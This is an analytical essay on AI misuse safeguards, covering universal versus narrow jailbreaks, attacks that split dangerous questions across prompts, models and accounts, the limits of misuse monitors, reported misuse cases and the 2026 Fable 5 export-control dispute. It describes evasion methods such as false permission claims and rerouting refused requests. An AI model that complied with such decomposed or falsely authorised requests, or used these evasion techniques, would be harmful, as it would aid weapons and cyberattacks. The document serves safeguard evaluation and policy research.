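Ten such jailbreaks would give the attacker a better than even chance of completing a short list of questions, but almost no chance of completing a long one. Twenty would probably be enough for the long list. If each took five hours to find, finding twenty would take 100 hours, twice the average time spent by the people who passed Anthropic's public challenge.

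The table also favors the attacker, because real jailbreaks often exploit the same weaknesses. A new one may mostly unlock questions that the others already cover, and a single fix may disable several at once. For a long project, combining narrow jailbreaks is therefore likely to be a worse choice than finding a universal one, so making universal jailbreaks harder to find doesn't leave the attacker an easy alternative. Combining narrow jailbreaks works best for a short list of questions, where the attacker may need only one or two of them anyway.

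### Questions that look harmless

An attacker who splits a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts may never trigger a refusal. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. An attacking model broke each dangerous question into parts, put them to a larger model with filters on its inputs and outputs, and used the replies to work out the answer. The questions were multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry that the filter had flagged as unsafe.

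They measured how much the attacking model learned. If p₀ is the probability it gave to the correct answer before the exchange, and p₁ is the probability afterwards, then

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

The logarithm measures how much the probability grew. Multiplying by p₁ gives little weight to a change that leaves the attacker almost as ignorant as before. A rise from 10% to 90% therefore counts 100 times as much as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold increases.

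With one attacking model, splitting leaked 0.95 on the biology questions, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreak method in which the attacker keeps rewriting its prompt. Splitting also triggered fewer filter flags, averaging 0.34 per biology attack instead of 1.15. On chemistry, the same model's advantage from splitting was not statistically significant, but a second attacking model did significantly better with splitting in both subjects.

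Glukhov and colleagues also proved that any defence that guarantees a limit on this leakage must make the model less useful to honest users, so a more accurate guard can't solve the problem by itself.

An attacker can split a harmful task between different models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this with an attacker who wanted working code with a deliberate security flaw. A strong model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote good code for an innocent request, which a jailbreak test would not count as a failure. A weaker open model, Llama 2 70B, then added the flaw. Together the two models succeeded on 43% of 300 tasks, compared with about 3% at best for Llama alone and none for Claude alone. GPT-4 graded the code, so these rates are approximate.

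Splitting questions seems to matter most against the models that are best at refusing. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 hard biology questions that weak models get wrong and well-guarded models refuse. They compared asking the questions directly, using four jailbreak methods, and splitting each question with help from a small open model.

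| Target model | Correct when asked directly | Correct with the best jailbreak | Correct with the improved splitting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

On GPT-5, splitting questions into parts was almost three times as successful as the best jailbreak, while on Gemini 2.5 Pro a jailbreak worked better. So as developers make jailbreaks harder, attackers have more reason to split their questions. The gain on GPT-5 is smaller than it looks, because the questions had four options each and guessing would score about 25%. Answers also counted as correct if several models agreed on them, and experts had not checked them. Choosing an option is also much easier than combining dozens of replies into a procedure that works in a laboratory.

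Anthropic relies on its guards to recognise such questions. But neither its 2025 safeguards report nor its February 2026 Risk Report gives a success rate for split questions, so it is hard to tell how well the guards do this.

### Can monitoring catch a split task?

A filter that judges one message at a time is poorly suited to catching split questions. In the 2025 tests, Brown and colleagues measured how often a filter rated a random dangerous prompt as more suspicious than a random safe one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The filter did so 71% of the time for jailbreaks but only 60% for split questions. Training it on examples of both raised the figures to 89% and 76%.

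Looking at a user's whole history helps. When a larger model read each user's most suspicious prompts together, its score rose from 71% to 86%. An attacker could still mix in harmless questions to cause many false alarms, or use several accounts.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a hacking attack that uses several accounts. An open model split each task into what looked like ordinary engineering jobs and gave them to separate copies of GPT-5.2. The open model solved none of the hard tasks alone, but solved 37–40% with this help. At a modest rate of false alarms, a standard monitor caught only a fifth of these attacks, although it caught nearly all attacks that split the task within one conversation.

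They then built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and uses a language model to examine suspicious groups. It caught the attacks about 30% earlier, with almost no delay for 99% of traffic. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of them across accounts, so a collection of narrow jailbreaks becomes riskier to use too. The advantage shrank as innocent traffic grew, which is a concern for services with many millions of users.

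Earlier detection matters because a developer can't take back an answer. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. The best kind ranked a random split attack as more suspicious than a random harmless task 95% of the time. But all the monitors were poor at raising their first alarm after the agent's first harmful step and before it completed the attacker's goal.

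Monitoring also works only if the monitor can see the relevant history, as *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) emphasises. A company can link accounts on its own service, but it can't see what an attacker asks a competitor's model or a model running on the attacker's own computer.

### What people caught misusing AI actually did

A spying campaign that used Claude Code, reported in November 2025, is a clear case of splitting. According to Brown and colleagues' 2026 summary of the report, the attackers targeted about 30 victims and divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic recognised the campaign only by combining evidence from separate sessions.

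The best public evidence for biology is Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, which describes five cases. All involved working scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, and Anthropic doesn't claim they meant harm.

| Work | How the person got help | What Anthropic's guards did |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application for research that would enhance the chikungunya virus | A platform that hid users' locations and sent refused requests to another company's model | Blocked the requests |
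| Planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Weeks of use from a disguised location, on older or smaller models | Kept the work off the stronger models |
| A grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system | About an hour with Claude Opus 5, through a reseller | Let it through, since its stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| A collection of venom toxins and a program to optimise them | Use from an unsupported region, for a stated medical purpose | Largely let it through |
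| Redesigning several toxins by computer | The same, with the toxins' identities kept vague in progress reports | Largely let it through |

Anthropic describes neither a universal jailbreak nor a narrow one that unlocked a specific answer in any of these cases. It mentions attempts to evade its classifiers, but the people involved mostly got help by disguising their location, using less protected models, or asking for things the safeguards allowed.

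The first two cases partly support the standard. The guards held, and Anthropic judged that the bird flu researcher got mostly clerical help from the weaker models. But blocking requests did not end the first project. The platform's operator returned within days of Anthropic banning the accounts, and later changed the service to send biology questions to more permissive models. Anthropic also found that the chikungunya research had continued, and that Claude had helped edit material describing the changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain.

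The other three cases are harder for the standard to address. Anthropic says its guards allowed the toxin work by design, because they are meant to keep novices from making known weapons. It concludes that a guard can't reliably identify a user's intentions in such technical work, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. That amounts to accepting that resistance to universal jailbreaks is not enough protection against specialists.

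Hackers seem to need even less effort. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, describes logs of prompts that Cisco's security group, Talos, collected from attackers' computers. The attackers used tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Usually an attacker just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated methods of deceiving the models. One attacker gave up on a guarded model and finished the job with an uncensored one. Another met resistance only after the model had built the attack tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* adds that criminals divided their work between sessions and files so that no single request looked harmful.

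A false claim of permission could itself be a universal jailbreak if it works on most hacking requests. Talos did not test how widely each claim worked, so we can't tell from the logs whether these jailbreaks were narrow or universal. The logs do suggest that many attackers didn't need the kind of jailbreak that takes experts hours to find. Biasini also reports that skill still made a large difference: novices produced malicious tools with limited functions, while advanced users got sophisticated results.

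All of this evidence comes from people who got caught. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Talos had the logs because hackers had accidentally exposed them online, and careless hackers may also use cruder methods. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical misuse. An attacker with a secret universal jailbreak would get past the safeguards that alerted Anthropic to the chikungunya project, and so is less likely to appear in a report. The cases show that people can get help without a universal jailbreak, but they don't show how often others use one.

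### Where the objections matter most

Concentrating on universal jailbreaks remains reasonable when the attacker is an amateur trying to make a known biological weapon. An amateur needs many correct answers, and one who split up the questions would have to combine the replies without being able to tell which were wrong. The main weakness in this argument is that an attacker might get enough help in a single session. That possibility will matter more as models make fewer mistakes, and it means developers should not take much comfort from a jailbreak working for only a day.

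The bottleneck objection is much stronger when the attacker is a specialist in biology or chemistry. Specialists may need only one or two answers, can recognise a good one, and can often present the question as legitimate research. Controlling who may use a model and restricting the few answers that matter most are likely to do more against them than making universal jailbreaks rarer.

Question splitting undermines the standard most in hacking, because many of the parts are ordinary programming tasks and an attacker can test the code by running it, without an expert. Attackers already split tasks this way. A model could therefore do much of the work in a cyberattack even if no search ever finds a universal jailbreak for it.

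## What happened when the US government acted on a narrow jailbreak?

In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass the model's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic withdrew the model from all users for 18 days. Nobody had shown that the method was a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak doesn't justify recalling a product if attackers can get the same help from other models. Officials considered a credible report of a bypass reason enough to intervene, especially since, they said, Anthropic had refused to act on it. Anthropic then proposed a severity scale with universality as only one of four factors.

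### From release to recall

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software.

The guards on Fable 5 held back a strong ability to exploit software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that, in tests without safeguards, Mythos 5 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (code that uses a flaw to attack a system) in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, previously the strongest model Anthropic offered to the public. When a guard flags a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead.

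On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to share its researchers' report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

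Later that day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, which News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes. Anthropic now needed a licence to give access to either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

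The government had never used export controls this way. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. But the Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that the government did not publish the order or its reasons at the time. The government's account therefore comes mostly from officials' posts and interviews.

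### Two accounts of one report

White House AI adviser David Sacks gave the government's fullest account in a post on X the next day. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, but Amodei had refused. Sacks called this "a reasonable safety request" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that he wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

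Officials objected to Anthropic's response as well as to the jailbreak. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, described the same finding very differently. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. According to Anthropic, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic warned that recalling models over findings like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

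That first statement did not mention that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Anthropic confirmed this in *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026.

Several outsiders sided with Anthropic on the facts. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Mowshowitz concluded in *The Once and Future Fable 3* that there had been no jailbreak, only the instruction to "fix this code", although he thinks the White House needs the power to take a model like Fable offline. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the same method worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls.

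One official explained the different treatment of the two models by telling Axios that other models fell short of the level Mythos had set and so were not national security threats. On this view, only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public, so a way around them mattered more than the particular answers it had produced. Officials had known about the method for less than a day and could not rule out that it would work on harder targets. But testers can check this by trying the method on such targets and comparing the results with those of weaker models. Officials published no such test, so the public case for the order depended on trusting whoever reported the jailbreak.

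### Did the jailbreak give attackers anything new?

Anthropic tested weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models it tested could write the same demonstration of the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. Anthropic concluded that the method exposed no capability unique to Mythos-level models.

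This is good evidence that the reported answers gave attackers little. It would be stronger if Anthropic had published success rates, since a model that finds a flaw once in 50 attempts is less useful than one that finds it every time. The comparison also covers only the vulnerabilities in the report, so by itself it can't show how the method would have done on harder ones.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new guard, which blocks the method in over 99% of cases. But it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about the model's restrictions when it first came out. Anthropic had admitted in its launch post that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

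The new guard probably did little to stop an attacker from finding these vulnerabilities. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic had just found that Opus 4.8 and other models could identify them. The guard would be more useful if the jailbreak also worked on flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find.

The government relaxed the controls in two stages. On 26 June, it allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos 5, and Lutnick wrote to Anthropic of "significant progress" in their talks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and those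 in place when the government imposed the controls, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

### How a safety margin produces harmless jailbreaks

Anthropic deliberately sets its guards to block some requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through.

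Suppose a guard scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks, and a jailbreak lowers every score by 25 points. The table compares a guard that blocks anything above 50 with a stricter one that blocks anything above 20.

| Request | Normal score | Score with the jailbreak | Guard that blocks above 50 | Guard that blocks above 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check code for common mistakes | 30 | 5 | Allows it anyway | Blocks it, but the jailbreak gets through |
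| Find a new flaw in widely used software | 60 | 35 | Blocks it, but the jailbreak gets through | Blocks it even with the jailbreak |
| Build a complete attack | 90 | 65 | Blocks it even with the jailbreak | Blocks it even with the jailbreak |

The same jailbreak gets something dangerous from the first guard but only a routine code check from the second. Anthropic calls the second kind of bypass minor because it reaches only into the safety margin or slightly beyond. It put Amazon's finding in this category, which ranks below both harmful narrow jailbreaks and universal ones.

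A larger margin also means that a model blocks more harmless requests, which people can then unlock with a jailbreak. A model that agrees to fix flaws in code cannot be jailbroken into doing so. If any bypass is grounds for a recall, a cautious developer is therefore more likely to face a recall than a developer whose model never blocked the request. This is the best argument against the standard officials seem to have applied.

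### Had testers really found no universal jailbreak?

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and named UK AISI among the testers. But in the system card, published three days earlier, AISI summarizes a jailbreak it had found within a few hours. This jailbreak got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, AISI extended the jailbreak to longer tasks in which the model uses tools. The model sometimes took several malicious steps, but AISI could not reliably get it to complete a long task.

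Both accounts can be true because Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak for hacking, in the system card, as one that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks". Anthropic's test tasks include writing ransomware and compromising a target system, and AISI's method did not reliably do that much. It might have qualified under the definitions used in biology, which count detailed answers to questions, but AISI did not report what share of questions the method got answered and did not call it universal.

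Counting tasks makes sense for a model that can carry out an attack by itself. AISI's test of GPT-5.5 also included tasks with several steps, and AISI reported a universal jailbreak in that test. But a skilled hacker can use single answers too, and Anthropic did not mention in its statement that AISI had found a way to get them. Anthropic's later claim that every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was minor is harder to defend, since AISI described its questions as offensive and the model's actions as malicious. AISI stressed that its results were interim and that the time it took did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other models.

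The other launch tests were more favourable to Anthropic, though several used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards instead of Fable 5.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
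| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, and about five on Boundary Point Jailbreaking | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No jailbreak |
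| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |

The last result shows how much the choice of attack matters. Thirty public jailbreaks got nothing from Fable 5, but within hours AISI's specialists built one that worked. The bounties also did not let participants automate attacks through direct access to the model or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic had expected its guards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Against AISI, they held up that long for long tasks but not for single questions.

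Later evidence supports Anthropic's narrower claim. Fable 5 also held up in FAR.AI's July test, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports.

### Why the biology standard fits hacking poorly

In biology, developers concentrate on universal jailbreaks because they expect an amateur to need sustained help. A hacker may not need sustained help, because one unknown flaw in widely used software can let an attacker into thousands of systems. A jailbreak that reveals a single flaw of this kind may therefore be enough for serious harm.

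Universality still matters for attacks with many steps. In one of AISI's simulated company networks, Mythos 5 without safeguards completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. A universal jailbreak could let someone repeat this kind of attack on one target after another.

The other difficulty is that defenders do much of the same work as attackers. In a post from early July, Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests into four categories.

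| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's guards should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
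| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, investigating attacks | Allow |

In cybersecurity, as in biology, a safeguard often can't distinguish professionals from criminals by the request alone. Blocking the request also harms security in a way that has no close equivalent in weapons work, because defenders can't repair flaws they can't find.

The boundary between high and low risk also moves because it depends on what other models can find. A list of test questions that represents dangerous hacking in June may be partly out of date by September. This makes a universal jailbreak harder to define for hacking than for questions about making a known virus.

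### A scale with a floor

Anthropic's July post also contains a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it developed with Project Glasswing partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. It reaches its maximum of 4 when the output matches the work of an expert, or greatly speeds experts up, and misuse would have severe consequences.
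- Breadth: how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same method works on. A method that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill in using language models an attacker needs to turn the method into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the method. A public method gets full marks, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets 0.

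If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the rater adds the four scores to get a provisional level.

Adding the scores can rank a minor jailbreak above a dangerous one. Suppose every axis ran from 0 to 4. A widely known trick that gives a slight advantage on many tasks might score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13, while a secret and difficult method that finds one catastrophic flaw might score only 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4. Anthropic therefore treats the provisional level as a minimum. Raters can raise it if one output is dangerous enough by itself, if the jailbreak can't be fixed soon, or if it is worse in combination with others.

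With the first of those exceptions, Anthropic concedes to the officials that even a narrow or unreliable jailbreak can deserve an urgent response if it reveals a critical flaw in widely used software. So being narrow did not by itself make Amazon's jailbreak harmless. Anthropic's better argument was that weaker models could produce the same results.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j, to show how capability gain affects a jailbreak's rating. In two of its examples, a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021. Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it then, and rates the jailbreak as severe. In the third, a model finds the flaw today. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so capability gain falls to zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in all three examples.

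Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0, however easy the method was to discover and use. The rating therefore depends heavily on the score for capability gain. The floor prevents a developer from arguing for a lower final level, but it doesn't apply if the developer scores capability gain at zero. The score also depends on a comparison with other public models, so if one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models are rated less severe even though the total danger has increased.

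### Who should decide how serious a jailbreak is?

CNAS had published its own proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It also has four axes, which overlap with Anthropic's.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of the output | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests | Breadth | Universality |
| Length of task, from one reply to long independent work | No separate axis | Depth |
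| Skill needed to use the method | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
| Number of people who can obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is a useful addition because it captures what was unusual about AISI's jailbreak, which worked on single questions across several areas of hacking but failed on long tasks. On Anthropic's scale, a rater would have to score that difference under breadth or capability gain.

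CNAS also wants someone other than the developer to assign the rating. Under its proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, try variations and test them on other companies' models. The government would then choose a response that matched the severity, from asking for a patch to restricting or cutting off access. That process would have produced the evidence missing on 12 June, although it would need to work within hours to prevent a similar order.

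Anthropic wants its scale to give companies and governments a common language, but it has not proposed an independent rater. This could be a problem, according to Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that developers listen to findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to fix the flaws. A shared scale would clarify those disputes but not settle them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry has used to rate security flaws for two decades.

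### The scale since August

Anthropic began using the scale's language when it released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5. It describes such a jailbreak as easy to discover, easy to turn into an attack, and universal on a model that gives attackers a lot of help.

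The September statement is weaker than Anthropic's June claim. It could be true even if Anthropic had found a universal jailbreak, because one that is secret or difficult to use might not be critical. The card does contain some evidence on whether Fable 5.1 has a universal jailbreak, since Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking the model and found none.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks, and Anthropic gave none of them a CJS level in the card. In ten of them, the testers split a task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow. Four of those ten led to a working exploit, each time with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well alone, which would again put capability gain at zero. A jailbreak scale doesn't fit this method well, because the safeguards were supposed to allow each request to Fable 5.1.

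Anthropic also changed what the guards block. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. The guards still block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to have. The model may also write inputs that demonstrate a flaw, but not a working exploit. Less than three months after the export order, Anthropic was allowing most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get.

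On 10 November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it with CVSS and lists capability gain, scope and ease of deployment among its criteria. These closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes.

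## How have outside reviewers judged the standard?

Outside reviewers disagree mainly about how much importance to give universal jailbreaks. UK AISI and FAR.AI both use them to measure the strength of a model's safeguards, but neither treats a failed search for one as proof that a model is safe to release. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic relies on them too heavily, and several independent testers measure something else. METR has seen confidential evidence from Anthropic, but it did so while reviewing other risks.

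### UK AISI's advice to developers

UK AISI reports how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, so it accepts the measure in practice. Its advice to developers is broader. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (2025) set out a plan with five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, including which attackers and which route to harm they should stop.
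2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Collect evidence of how well they work.
4. Plan how to keep testing them after release.
5. Argue from this evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, or admit that they are not.

A search for universal jailbreaks provides evidence for the third step but can't replace the first, because needing seven hours of expert work to find a jailbreak might stop some kinds of attackers but be far too little to stop others.

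*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could carry out the whole plan. The researchers work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), Redwood Research, the research programme MATS and MIT. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents their method as one of several possible paths.

They define a universal jailbreak more strictly than Anthropic or OpenAI does. The jailbreak must turn any question into a prompt that gets the same answer an unrestricted model would give, and applying it must be automatic or trivially easy. The four jailbreaks that passed Anthropic's public challenge would not meet this definition, because they did not work automatically on each new question.

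Clymer and colleagues measure how much time an attacker needs to get any given number of answers, whether with a universal jailbreak or with narrow ones. They don't make the absence of a universal jailbreak the condition for release.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

The calculation has six steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to the weapon. They keep it from the team that builds the safeguards.
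2. Red teamers try to get the requests answered, in any order. The developer records their time and grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an unrestricted model's answer.
3. A separate red team tests how long it takes to get back in after an account ban, and the developer adds this time.
4. The developer combines the results into E(r), the total time needed to get around the safeguards for r requests.
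5. Experts estimate how many people attempt an attack each year, how long they are willing to spend, and how likely they are to succeed in that time, both without AI and with an unrestricted model.
6. The developer calculates the expected harm with the guarded model and subtracts the expected harm without any model.

The expected harm per year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts, D is the average damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. (The printed formula for the case without AI uses the success curve for the unrestricted model, which seems to be a misprint.)

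Safeguards change the result by slowing attackers down. If an attacker puts Q requests a week to an unrestricted model, r requests take r/Q weeks. With the guarded model, the same progress takes longer:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q).

Suppose ten novices a year attempt an attack, and each success would cause $1 billion of damage. Half are willing to work for four weeks, 30% for 12 and 20% for 24. Each week of work raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points without AI, or by 0.5 points with an unrestricted model that answers ten questions a week. Attackers ignore the guarded model if they would do better without it.

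Three companies release guarded models. Model A has a universal jailbreak that takes four weeks to find, and model B has one that takes 12 weeks. Model C has no universal jailbreak, but an attacker can find a narrow jailbreak for each question in four hours.

| | Success after 4 weeks | Success after 12 weeks | Success after 24 weeks | Average success | Expected harm per year | Harm added by the model |
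|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 1.04% | $104 million | – |
| Unrestricted model | 2% | 6% | 12% | 5.2% | $520 million | $416 million |
| Model A | 0.4% | 4% | 10% | 3.4% | $340 million | $236 million |
| Model B | 0.4% | 1.2% | 6% | 1.76% | $176 million | $72 million |
| Model C | 1% | 3% | 6% | 2.6% | $260 million | $156 million |

If the limit on added harm were $200 million a year, the companies could release models B and C but not A. Model C adds more than twice as much expected harm as model B, even though it is the only one of the three without a universal jailbreak. A test based only on whether a universal jailbreak exists would wrongly rank C as safer than B.

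The ranking changes if someone publishes model B's jailbreak. Attackers then no longer need the 12-week search, and the model adds $416 million a year, as much as an unrestricted one. Model C is less exposed because a published narrow jailbreak helps only people with the same question.

Clymer and colleagues simulate this kind of sudden failure. In their example, risk rises quickly after a universal jailbreak appears and later levels off, but it takes three months to pass the limit. A developer that repairs the safeguards or restricts access within one month stays below the limit. They acknowledge that the one-month figure is arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on the simulation's settings. They treat a universal jailbreak as an emergency the developer must be able to survive, which is close to Anthropic's reasoning about rapid repair. However, Anthropic has not published how long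 its repairs take, so outsiders can't check whether it would meet such a deadline.

### Where the calculation is weakest

The method has the same main gap as Anthropic's argument. Clymer and colleagues count something as an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it, so their calculation leaves out anyone who gets a complete plan in a day. They acknowledge that this kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few requests could lead to serious harm, and they leave very fast attacks as an open question.

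The experts must also estimate quantities that nobody has measured. Doubling the number of attackers in the example would double every figure for added harm. Model C would then go over the limit at $312 million and model B would stay under it at $144 million, but the order of the models would not change. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing safeguards than for deciding whether a particular model is safe enough.

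Anthropic cited the lack of real-world statistics as a reason not to set an acceptable level of risk. Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They have a good case, because a developer that sets no number still has to decide whether its safeguards are sufficient, and outsiders can't see which assumptions it relied on.

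Some of Clymer and colleagues' advice on red teaming would improve existing tests even if a developer doesn't attempt the full calculation. They say red teamers should not own shares in the developer or gain from the model's release, and should be able to buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a real attacker could. Their hypothetical developer also buys up jailbreaks that a novice could afford, and they assume a novice has less than $30,000. The top rewards in 2025 were below that amount, but Anthropic's $45,000 reward and OpenAI's $50,000 reward are now above it.

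### FAR.AI's minimum standard

FAR.AI also counts universal jailbreaks, but uses them to set a minimum standard. Timm and colleagues argue that setting a minimum is much easier than deciding how much robustness is enough, which requires a full safety case. They say a developer should at least use the defences its competitors already have in place against attacks that anyone can readily find.

The Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published in July 2026, covers hacking and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Under the standard, no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks should reliably get practical help from the model. To meet it, they recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, putting independent filters on its inputs and outputs, and training it to prioritise trusted instructions over a user's.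 They also advise developers to test combinations of attacks, because a defence that stops each technique separately may fail when they are combined.

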